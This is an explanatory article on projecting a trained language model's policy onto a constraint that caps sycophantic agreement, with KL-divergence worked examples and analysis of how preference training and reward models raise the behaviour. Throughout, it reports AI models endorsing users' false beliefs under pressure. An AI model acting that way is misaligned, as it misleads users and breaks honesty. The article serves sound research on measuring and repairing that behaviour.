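# Removing a behaviour from a trained language model by projecting its policy onto a constraint

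## What it means to project a policy onto a constraint

Projecting a policy onto a constraint is a method for making an unwanted behaviour rarer in a trained language model while changing the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible. Of all the models that stay within a chosen limit on how often the behaviour occurs, the method picks the one whose mix of responses is most like the original model's. The mathematics comes from statistics and is decades older than language models.

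Developers usually train a chat model in stages. The model first learns to predict text, then to imitate example conversations (supervised fine-tuning). Many pipelines then add preference training, in which people, or other models standing in for them, compare responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This last stage can also make unwanted behaviours more common. A well-studied example is sycophancy, here meaning endorsing a user's mistaken beliefs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured it in OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers release a checkpoint after each stage. The study asked the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions, all of which it answered correctly, and then challenged the answers in eleven phrasings of varying force. The model gave up its correct answer in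 12% of cases before preference training and in 32% afterwards.

As a simplified example, suppose that on prompts where the user is wrong, a model agrees with the user 30% of the time before preference training and 60% of the time after it. Its developers want to bring the rate back to 30% or lower. They could return to the earlier model, but they would also lose the useful things the model learned in preference training.

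### Policies, features and constraints

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The product of these probabilities along a response is the probability of the whole response. So for each prompt $x$ the model defines a probability distribution over complete responses $y$. This distribution is the model's *policy*, $\pi(y \mid x)$. The model before preference training has the *base policy* and the model after it has the *trained policy*. ("Base model" often means a raw pre-trained model. The base policy is the model as it stood just before the stage that raised the behaviour, which in the OLMo case is the fine-tuned checkpoint.)

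A *feature* is a function that scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ for the behaviour. For agreement, $A(x,y) = 1$ if the response endorses the user's stance and $0$ otherwise. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this feature in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and note that it ignores whether the stance is true. Agreement is sycophancy only when the stance is false, so the feature measures sycophancy only on prompts chosen to meet that condition.

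Average $A$ over the responses that a policy gives to such prompts and the result is the policy's agreement rate. Statisticians call averages of this kind moments, and a limit on one is a *moment constraint*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[A(x,y)] \le 0.30,$$

where $x$ ranges over prompts with a wrong user. No single response can break this limit, because the limit applies to the distribution as a whole. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, illustrate the difference with a model that must always write about sports and must mention a female character in half of its texts. One can check the first condition text by text. The second makes sense only for the whole output.

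### Measuring how far one policy is from another

To speak of the "closest" policy one needs a measure of distance, and the method uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy $\pi$ and an old policy $\tau$, on a given prompt,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\tau(y)}.$$

The divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

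Suppose that every prompt in the running example has the same agreement rates, and look only at whether a response agrees. The divergence of a policy that agrees 30% of the time from one that agrees 60% of the time is

$$0.3 \log \frac{0.3}{0.6} + 0.7 \log \frac{0.7}{0.4} = -0.208 + 0.392 = 0.184 \text{ nats}.$$

Swapping the two policies gives 0.192, so the order matters. This is one reason why KL divergence is not a distance in the strict mathematical sense. Csiszar (1975) showed in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* that it behaves more like a squared distance. The order also matters in practice, because the divergence is infinite if the new policy gives any probability to a response that the trained policy could never produce. A repair that keeps the divergence finite can therefore only reweight responses to which the trained policy already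 gives some probability, however small.

The divergence is an average over all possible responses, which are too many to sum over, but we can estimate it by sampling. The usual method, shown in Lambert's *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, is to generate responses from the new model, add up the log-probabilities of their tokens under each model, and subtract. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) explains that the divergence over whole responses equals the sum of the expected divergences at each token, with the expectation taken over prefixes generated by the new policy. A change of 0.001 nats per token therefore adds up to 0.5 nats over a 500-token response.

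### The closest policy within the limit

Infinitely many policies have an agreement rate of at most 30%, including the base policy, a policy that never agrees with anybody, and a policy that answers every prompt with the same irrelevant sentence. The *projected policy* is the one in this set with the smallest KL divergence from the trained policy.

The set is convex because a blend of two policies that each stay within 30% also stays within 30%. Csiszar proved that a distribution has at most one closest point in a convex set, and that this point exists under mild conditions, which an agreement limit meets. So exactly one policy in the set is closest to the original.

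Reducing a policy's rate of agreement from 60% to 30% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.184 nats from the original policy. The minimum rises to 0.335 nats for 20% agreement and 0.916 nats for a policy that never agrees. If the constraint allows at most 30% agreement, the closest permitted policy therefore agrees exactly 30% of the time.

Policies with the same agreement rate can differ in everything else. Suppose a user asserts that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the possible responses fall into four kinds. The table gives invented probabilities that match the running example.

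| Response | Base policy | Trained policy | Projected policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees briefly | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Agrees and elaborates | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Corrects and explains | 20% | 30% | 52.5% |
| Corrects without explaining | 50% | 10% | 17.5% |
| *Agreement rate* | *30%* | *60%* | *30%* |
| *KL divergence from the trained policy* | *0.585* | *0* | *0.184* |

Preference training doubled this model's agreement rate and changed how it corrects people. The share of corrections that came with an explanation rose from less than a third under the base policy to three quarters under the trained policy. Returning to the base policy would undo both changes. The projected policy halves the probability of each agreeing response and raises each correcting response by the same factor of 1.75, so three quarters of its corrections still come with an explanation.

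The numbers also satisfy a version of Pythagoras' theorem that Csiszar proved. The base policy lies 0.401 nats from the projected policy, which lies 0.184 nats from the trained policy, and these add up to the 0.585 nats between the base and trained policies. Any policy that meets the limit exactly must lie at least 0.184 nats from the trained policy. Returning to the base policy would add 0.401 nats of changes that the limit doesn't require.

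If the trained policy is already inside the set, it is its own closest point, so projection doesn't change it. This case may be common. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three open models and found that preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In the other five, a limit set at the score before preference training would leave the trained model unchanged.

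### How training arrives at the trained policy

KL divergence also appears in preference training itself. In the standard form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, which assigns each response a score $r(x,y)$ meant to reflect what people prefer. They then look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

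The *KL weight* $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the base policy. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter for the reciprocal of this price, so their large $\beta$ is a small one in this notation.) If the optimisation worked perfectly and the model could represent any distribution at all, the result would be

$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

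Each response's new probability is its base probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, divided by the total over all responses so that the probabilities sum to one.

In the table, training multiplied the four probabilities by 1, 4, 1.5 and 0.2. For the formula to give these factors, the reward model must score an elaborate agreement above an unexplained correction by $\beta \log 20$, or about $3\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 0.3 is enough. The reward model must also score an explained correction about $2\beta$ above an unexplained one. The same reward function produced both the change the developers regret and the one they want to keep.

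The projection minimises divergence from the trained policy. This is easy to confuse with the divergence penalised during training, which is measured from the base policy.

How well the formula describes a real model depends on the training recipe. Lambert notes that many recent recipes, including those for GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3, have dropped the penalty, and without it the formula does not apply. The projection is still well defined for such a model, because its definition depends only on the trained policy and the limit. But methods that make the repair by adjusting the reward can't rely on the formula to turn that adjustment into the right policy.

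### Why the closest one

The main reason to keep the projected policy close to the original is to preserve what else the model learned in training. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* lists a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among the likely contributors. OpenAI also describes the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Removing everything the model learned from such a signal would remove the useful part too.

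Khalifa and colleagues recount that earlier attempts to optimise language models for a score often produced text that scored well but read badly, and that researchers came to blame this on too much drift from the original model. Lambert reports a later study in which KL drift also predicted how much of its earlier skills a model lost in learning a new task, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. However, the study put the original policy first in the divergence, the reverse of the order in the projection, and it concerned learning new tasks rather than repairing a fault.

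Shore and Johnson (1978), in *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, give a consistency argument for using KL divergence rather than another measure of closeness. They consider someone who has an estimate of a distribution and then learns new facts about its averages, and they require that different ways of taking the same facts into account give the same result. They express this requirement as four axioms and show that only minimising KL divergence, or something with the same minima, satisfies them all. But the theorem is about inference, and developers who cap an agreement rate are choosing how a model should behave, not learning a fact about the world, so the argument applies by analogy at best.

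The closest policy is not necessarily the most useful one. KL divergence depends on the probabilities of responses, not their content. If 1% of a model's answers to a medical question include a vital warning, a policy that removes those answers is only 0.01 nats away, the same distance as one that removes any other 1%. Reducing a bad behaviour can also reduce good qualities that occur with it. A model that learned to be warm mainly in its agreeing responses will lose some of its warmth when those responses become rarer. Shapira and colleagues prove that their correction is the smallest in KL terms, but leave to future work whether it preserves more of the benefits of training than cruder corrections do.

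### Origins

The principle goes back to Kullback's *Information Theory and Statistics* (1959), and statisticians call it minimum discrimination information. It says to choose, among the distributions that fit some known averages, the one that diverges least from a prior estimate. Two years earlier, the physicist Edwin Jaynes had proposed the principle of maximum entropy, which is the special case where the prior estimate treats all outcomes as equally likely. In 1975 Csiszar described the choice geometrically as a projection and proved convergence for a family of iterative algorithms, including the one survey statisticians call raking. Khalifa and colleagues brought the approach to language models in 2020, using GPT-2 as the prior estimate, and *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the same kind of projection to a model's final answers under safety and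 fairness constraints. Shapira and colleagues chose a constraint that fits the failure described above. Their no-amplification constraint caps the agreement rate at the base policy's own, which is 30% in the running example.

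## Finding out whether training raised the behaviour

A cap at the base policy's own rate has no effect unless training raised that rate, so developers first need to measure how often each policy agrees with users who are wrong. They also need to check that the user's stance causes the agreement. If the rate did rise, they need to know why, because the cause may be a fault in the training data or the reward model that they can fix.

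### Measuring the two rates

Developers usually test this with two versions of each question. In an example from Shapira and colleagues, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." The neutral version leaves out that sentence. Developers sample many responses to both versions from the base policy and the trained policy, then count how often each policy gives the user's wrong answer. Taking only the most probable response to each prompt isn't enough, since the result wouldn't change if the probability of the wrong answer rose from 10% to 40%.

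The rates need confidence intervals. Suppose the trained policy agrees in 60% of 2,000 responses, ten for each of 200 prompts. If the responses were independent, the 95% interval would be about ±2 percentage points. But responses to the same prompt tend to be similar. If all ten always matched, there would be only 200 independent observations, and the interval would be ±7 points. A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts, with all their responses, accounts for this similarity. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) resample their questions this way in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*. An interval of ±7 points is narrow enough to distinguish 60% from 30%, but a rise of 4 points could go undetected. That is about the average rise Yang and colleagues found where preference training raised the score at all. Adding prompts narrows the interval more reliably than adding responses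 per prompt.

The choice of test can matter more than the sample size. The table shows five measurements of OLMo 3 7B just before and just after preference training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User disputes a correct answer without naming another (Blank and colleagues) | 12.5% | 31.6% |
| User disputes a correct answer and names a wrong one (Blank and colleagues) | 97.5% | 96.7% |
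| User rebuts correct answers in mathematics and medicine (Yang and colleagues) | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| User states an opinion (Yang and colleagues) | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| User asks for personal advice (Yang and colleagues) | 83.9% | 87.9% |

A team that used only the second test would have concluded that preference training did no harm, because the rate there was already so close to 100% that it had no room to rise. The test prompts should therefore resemble what the model's users write, and the results should be broken down by wording.

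Testing every checkpoint is also useful. On the opinion questions, OLMo 3's largest rise after fine-tuning was 11.7 points. It came after preference training, in a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The right base policy for that behaviour is therefore the checkpoint before the final stage.

### Agreement and ignorance

A model that gives the user's wrong answer might have given it even if the user had stated no view. The rate of that answer on neutral prompts is an estimate of how often this happens. Suppose that in the running example both policies give the same wrong answer to 10% of neutral prompts. The user's stance then accounts for 20 points of the base policy's 30% and 50 points of the trained policy's 60%. If the neutral rate had instead risen from 10% under the base policy to 40% under the trained policy, the model would have lost knowledge, and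 a limit on agreement would address the wrong problem.

Many studies account for a model's ignorance by dropping questions it can't answer. De Marez and colleagues keep a question only if the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one on a neutral prompt and also produces it at least once in 20 free-form attempts. When they compare two models, they use only the questions that qualify for both. Otherwise the models' rates could differ because different questions qualified. This filtering makes the test easier. Blank and colleagues evaluated 49 checkpoints on 14,042 questions, and only 1,032 of the questions were answered correctly by every checkpoint.

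*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) adds a third answer option, "uncertain". It counts a change from correct or uncertain to the user's wrong answer as agreement, and counts changes from correct to uncertain separately. The separate count helps in judging a repair later, because a model can stop agreeing with users by answering "uncertain" instead.

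Even on questions the model knows, the rate depends on both how strongly the user's claim pulls the model towards it and how large a lead the model's own answer had beforehand. The answer changes when the pull exceeds the lead. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured both in 13 checkpoints. Training after the base model, meaning the raw pre-trained model, made the lead about two to twenty times larger. As a result, when the claim appeared in the question itself, later models often changed their answers less than the base models did, though the claim pulled on them no less. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", every later checkpoint abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did at the same level of certainty. Yao and colleagues think such differences explain much of the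 disagreement about where sycophancy comes from. For instance, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that base models generally give way much less than later ones, whereas Yang and colleagues found high rates before preference training.

Another control is to vary who makes the claim. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, put the same false claims to four frontier models under different names. The models followed a claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and most often when it came from an apparently credible source. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference. Much of what looks like deference to the user therefore seems to be a general readiness to use information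 in the prompt, which is often good. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestions far less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21% against 78%), but it also accepted suggestions from credible sources much less often (27% against 98%), including correct ones. So the test set should include some true claims and some credible sources. If training also made the model more responsive to these, a cap on agreement may suppress behaviour the developers want.

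### Why training changes the rate

If the rate did rise, the idealised formula for the trained policy, with its weights of $e^{r/\beta}$, helps to explain why. Shapira and colleagues use it to find exactly how much the rate of any behaviour changes. For a feature $g$ on a given prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

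The proof starts from the average of $g$ under the trained policy, which is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z$. Subtracting $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g]$ and putting both terms over $Z$ gives the numerator $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g\,e^{r/\beta}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{r/\beta}]$, which is the covariance of $g$ and $e^{r/\beta}$ under the base policy. So training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with the exponentiated reward among the base policy's responses.

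Agreement has only two outcomes, which makes the formula simpler. Let $p$ be the base policy's agreement rate, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing and its other responses. Then $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[A\,e^{r/\beta}] = p\,m_1$ and $Z = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$, so the covariance is $p\,m_1 - p\,Z = p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$ and

$$\text{change in agreement rate} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

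The Great Wall example provides a check. Weighted by the base probabilities, its multipliers (1 and 4 for the agreeing responses, 1.5 and 0.2 for the corrections) average 2 for agreement and 0.571 for correction. These multipliers already include the division by $Z$, so the change is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times (2 - 0.571) = 0.30$, which matches the rise from 30% to 60%. Training multiplied the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0 = 3.5$. Shapira and colleagues build their closed-form penalty from the same ratio.

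The factor $p(1-p)$ explains why a policy that is already certain of its answer barely moves. If the base policy agrees only 1% of the time even after reading the user's claim, an odds ratio of 3.5 raises that rate to just 3.4%. Most of a rise in the average rate should therefore come from prompts on which the base policy was unsure. But a large enough reward gap can still move a nearly certain policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.7 multiplies the odds by about 1,100, which raises agreement from 1% to 92%.

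### When stronger optimisation reverses the direction

If $\beta$ is large, training changes the model only slightly and $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. The change in the rate is then roughly $\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(A, r)/\beta$, and its sign depends only on the *mean reward gap*, the average reward of agreeing responses minus the average reward of correcting ones. This gap is easy to estimate, but it can give the wrong sign when $\beta$ is small, because the exponential then gives more weight to the highest rewards and a few extreme responses can outweigh all the others.

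Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which rare, highly rewarded corrections reverse a rise in agreement. The opposite case, in which rare agreeing responses reverse a fall, is more worrying. Suppose the reward model scores every correction at 1 and every agreeing response at 0, except that one agreeing response in a hundred, perhaps an unusually eloquent one, scores 3. The mean gap strongly favours correction, which predicts that training will lower agreement. With $\beta = 1$ it does, from 30% to 16%. With $\beta = 0.25$ training raises agreement to 93%, because the rare response has a weight of about 163,000, against 55 for a correction.

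The same thing can happen without any further training. In *best-of-N* selection, a developer draws $N$ responses from the base policy and returns the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if ties are negligible, this changes the rate of a behaviour by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\; U^{N-1}\big),$$

where $U(y)$ is the share of base responses that score no higher than $y$. Unlike the formula for training, this one describes the actual procedure and doesn't assume that an optimisation worked perfectly. Only the ranking of responses matters, not the size of the rewards. In the example above (breaking ties at random), choosing the best of 4 responses brings agreement down to 2%. But larger $N$ makes it more likely that the rare response is among the candidates, and agreement is back at 30% with about 119 draws and passes 50% with about 231.

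Developers should therefore measure the gap at the strength of optimisation they use, with enough samples to include rare kinds of response. If one kind makes up 1% of agreeing responses, a sample of 64 agreeing responses has a 53% chance of containing none of that kind.

### From raters' choices to the reward

Developers usually fit the reward model to raters' comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that raters prefer one response to another equal the difference between their rewards. Only mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them, bear directly on whether agreement earns more than correction. Shapira and colleagues summarise them in a *mixed-pair bias statistic*:

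$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right],$$

where $y_1$ is an agreeing response, $y_0$ a correcting one, both drawn from the base policy, and $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$ is the share of raters who prefer the first. If the raters' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model learns them perfectly, each term equals a difference in rewards, so $B$ equals the mean reward gap.

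$B$ can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, because it averages log-odds rather than votes. Suppose raters prefer agreement to a correction 60% of the time for nine tenths of the agreeing responses, but only 1% of the time for the remaining tenth, which contain something absurd. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the first group contributes $0.9 \times 0.405 = 0.365$ to $B$ and the second contributes $0.1 \times (-4.595) = -0.460$, so $B$ is about $-0.09$. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen with any majority short of unanimity.

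A negative $B$ also doesn't rule out that training raised the behaviour, because $B$ predicts the direction of change only for gentle training, where $\beta$ is large. In this example, training lowers agreement only if $\beta$ is above roughly 10. With $\beta = 1$, the absurd responses almost disappear, the mildly preferred ones become more likely, and agreement rises from 30% to 37%.

Real reward models fit imperfectly. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error in the predicted preference probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that the true and predicted probabilities all lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Then

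$$\text{mean reward gap} \;\ge\; B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and an average error of 5 points, the bound guarantees a positive gap only when $B$ exceeds 0.56, which corresponds to raters preferring agreement about 64% of the time on every pair. With $\delta = 0.01$ the threshold is above 5, and the bound is of little use. Shapira and colleagues show that the gap can be negative even when $B$ is positive. In their example, which has four responses whose preferences no Bradley–Terry model can reproduce, $B$ is 0.316 but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of $-0.066$.

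Raters may favour agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that checking whether raters agree with each other won't necessarily catch biases that come from shared working conditions, and the same is true of a shared misconception.

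Sycophancy can also rise without biased raters, as the OLMo 3 data show. Blank and colleagues had a language model score every preference pair for agreement, using Shapira and colleagues' definition. Agreement was slightly rarer in the preferred responses (5.9%) than in the rejected ones (6.4%). When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was preferred 10.6% of the time. On this evidence, preference training should have made the model less sycophantic, but its rate of sycophancy more than doubled.

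Blank and colleagues trace the rise to the models that wrote the responses. In half of the data, a large model wrote every preferred response and a much smaller one wrote every rejected response, and the large model was over 20 times as likely to give way when challenged. Swapping the two brought the student's rate down to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the log-ratio of the teachers' rates predicted the student's rate with an $R^2$ of 0.76. These results are consistent with the covariance theorem, which holds for whatever reward the training in effect optimises. But they show the limits of the labeller-bias analysis, which treats each prompt separately and assumes unlimited comparisons for each one. The OLMo 3 data contained almost no conversations in which a user disputes a fact, so the model must have generalised from differences between the teachers on other subjects.

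### Measuring the gap in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how common reward gaps are. They took questions from factual benchmarks and added either a suggested answer or an "Are you sure?" challenge. For each prompt they generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 under an instruction to correct it, then scored all 128 with public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar across the reward models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenges. Since correction had the higher average reward on most prompts, a rise in the overall rate of agreement has to come from the minority where it didn't, or from the tails of the reward distributions.

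Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They ran best-of-N selection on the two groups of prompts, using a separate fine-tuned model as the base policy. As $N$ grew, agreement rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap. The fine-tuned model was also more sycophantic after further training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

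The best-of-N result is weaker evidence than it may look, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the responses. It mainly confirms that a gap measured on responses written under instruction carries over to another model's natural responses. The PPO comparison does involve training, but it covers only one pair of checkpoints. The two instructions also produce different tones as well as different verdicts. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may partly reward an encouraging tone, and they didn't control for length or sentiment. A developer can avoid most of these problems by sampling from the base policy without special instructions and sorting the responses afterwards, though some prompts may then yield few agreeing responses.

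### Fixing the cause or offsetting the effect

If the data or the reward model is the likely cause, fixing it is the better repair where feasible. Biased comparisons need new raters or new labels, whereas in the OLMo 3 case Blank and colleagues recommend choosing teacher models with similar rates of sycophancy. They also tried filtering out up to 60,000 of the pairs most associated with the behaviour, but this had little effect, apparently because the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset.

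Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, propose looking for such problems before training. They use interpretability tools to list the concepts that distinguish preferred from rejected responses, so that developers can decide which the model should not learn. To test remedies, they planted unwanted traits in 5% of a model's training data. Three remedies substantially reduced these traits: steering the model's internal activations during training, adding a prompt that accounts for the trait, and subtracting a score for the trait from the reward. Filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for diffuse traits, which fits what Blank and colleagues found.

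Projection brings the measured rate back to the limit without fixing the faulty reward, and every other effect of that reward stays in the policy. In the Great Wall example, two thirds of the base policy's agreeing responses were brief, while two thirds of the trained policy's were elaborate. The projected policy agrees less often than the trained one, but it still elaborates on the mistake in two thirds of the responses where it agrees.

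## Writing the constraint

Once developers know that training raised the rate, they have to choose a feature, the prompts to average over and a limit, which together define the moment constraint that the repaired policy must satisfy. The projection meets this constraint at the lowest possible divergence, so a poor choice of any of the three can give a policy that satisfies the constraint without fixing the problem.

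### The feature

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues against measuring sycophancy by agreement alone. It defines sycophancy as a shift in the response towards a cue from the user that lowers the response's quality. A simple agreement feature can still work if every prompt contains a false view held by the user. Agreement then always follows a cue and always lowers quality, and neutral versions of the prompts show how much of the agreement is a shift. But the feature misses responses that mislead without agreeing, for example by leaving out an objection. Shapira and colleagues warn that neutrality is hard to tell apart from soft endorsement.

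A graded score between 0 and 1 can separate a brief agreement from an elaborate one, but its scale affects the result. In the Great Wall example, an elaborate agreement scores 1, a correction scores 0, and the score of a brief agreement varies. In each of the last three rows, the limit is the base policy's average score.

| Policy | Agrees briefly | Agrees and elaborates | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
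| Base | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Trained | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Projected, brief agreement scores 1 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Projected, brief agreement scores 0.5 | 15.0% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| Projected, brief agreement scores 0.25 | 21.2% | 9.7% | 30.9% |

In the last row, brief agreement has such a low score that it becomes more common than under the trained policy, and total agreement ends above the base policy's 30% even though the constraint holds. Multiplying every score and the limit by the same number doesn't affect the result, but changing the relative spacing of the scores does, and developers rarely have a principled reason for choosing one spacing over another. A binary feature avoids this choice but treats all agreement alike.

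### The gate

Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, so we need a *gate*, a rule that determines which prompts the constraint applies to. Shapira and colleagues build the gate into the feature by multiplying $A$ by an indicator that equals 1 when the user's stance is false and 0 otherwise.

Suppose developers leave the gate out. Half of their prompts come from users who are right, and the base policy agrees with these users 90% of the time and the trained policy 95%. The other half come from users who are wrong, where the rates are 30% and 60%, as before. Training has raised overall agreement from 60% to 77.5%, and the developers cap it at 60%.

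When one limit covers several kinds of prompt, the closest policy multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor on all of them, here about 0.336. The factor is the same because each additional point of reduction adds more divergence the further a prompt's log-odds have already moved. If one prompt's log-odds had moved further than another's, shifting some of the reduction to the other prompt would lower the total divergence.

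| | Base | Trained | Projected, no gate | Projected, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct users | 90% | 95% | 86.5% | 95% |
| Agreement with wrong users | 30% | 60% | 33.5% | 30% |
| Overall agreement | 60% | 77.5% | 60% | 62.5% |

Without the gate, the model contradicts 13.5% of correct users, up from 5% under the trained policy, and it still agrees with wrong users more often than the base policy did. The gated version does better on both counts and diverges slightly less (0.092 nats averaged over all prompts, against 0.098). Because the gated feature is zero on half of the prompts, its mean under the base policy is 30% on the other half but 15% over all prompts. If the constraint is averaged over all prompts, the limit must therefore be 15%.

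Experiments on real models show the same side effect, often in a stronger form. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open models changed a correct answer under pressure alone and whether they corrected a wrong one when given a reference note. They then trained the models to hold their correct answers under pressure. In 9 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset where this worked, the models also became less likely to accept evidence on at least one measure. In the worst case, the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B gave way fell by 33 points on a fact-checking dataset, but the rate at which it accepted correct evidence fell by about 50 points.

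Steering a model's internal activations does similar damage. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed sycophantically in 93% of cases when the prompt was casual, but in only 5% when it was neutral. Steering reduced agreement with correct statements of hard facts by 3% on casual prompts and by 30% on neutral ones, so it did most of its damage where there was almost no sycophancy to remove. Steering only when the wording is casual and the user is wrong would exclude the neutral prompts.

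A gate in the constraint defines the right target, but a model may not be able to reach it. When Ma and colleagues trained on both goals together, they still failed to improve both in 7 of 16 combinations. In their work on in-context updating, Shapira and colleagues tried steering and system prompts that warned only about the user's claims. Both methods made models less likely to follow reliable sources as well as users, and the two reductions correlated at 0.87 in frontier models and 0.90 in open ones. The researchers also found that the two behaviours depend on overlapping sets of weights. This is another reason to keep test cases where the user is correct, even though the gate exempts them from the constraint.

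In a conversation, the gate has to depend on the model's own earlier answer. "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" is a fair objection only if the first answer was wrong. Reply length also matters. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when a model can't finish reasoning, caving in and correcting itself behave like one tendency to change the answer, so suppressing one suppresses the other. When the model has room to reason, they behave like separate tendencies. Measurements from short, cut-off replies would therefore make the gate look harder to achieve than it is. All of this assumes that the gate can tell who is right, but in practice it sometimes gets this wrong.

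### The limit

The no-amplification limit is the base policy's rate. It removes only the agreement that training added, and it doesn't require deciding how much agreement is acceptable. An absolute limit doesn't depend on an earlier checkpoint, but a limit of 10%, for example, requires a KL divergence of at least 0.551 nats from the trained policy, compared with 0.184 for the no-amplification limit. A third option is to set the limit a fixed margin below the base policy's rate. A margin of 10 points would put the limit at 20% here.

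Once the base policy's rate is known, each form can be rewritten as any other. The choice of form matters for graded scores from a model trained on comparisons. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* that such comparisons determine the score only up to a constant, which can differ for every prompt. An absolute threshold on the score therefore has no fixed meaning. A margin avoids this problem because it uses the difference between two policies on each prompt, so the constant cancels. A binary agreement rate has a natural zero, so either a threshold or a margin works.

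A cap at the base policy's rate also keeps whatever was wrong with the base policy. When Yang and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B on requests for personal advice, the rate was already 83.9% before preference training, so the cap would remove only the 4 points added since. Choosing an earlier reference doesn't reliably help. The raw pre-trained model scored 52.9% on the same test, which would make a much stricter limit, but 78.4% when users rebutted correct answers, well above the 63.8% of the preference-trained model. A limit of 78.4% would have no effect at all. (Raw models need a different prompt format, so these comparisons are rough.)

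The measurements by Yao and colleagues help explain why the reference matters so much. Raw pre-trained models already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable source's, but they rarely gave in to a bare objection. A cap at the raw model's rate would therefore mainly reduce how often the model gives in to objections, and would leave most of its deference to claims in place, including its useful sensitivity to expertise.

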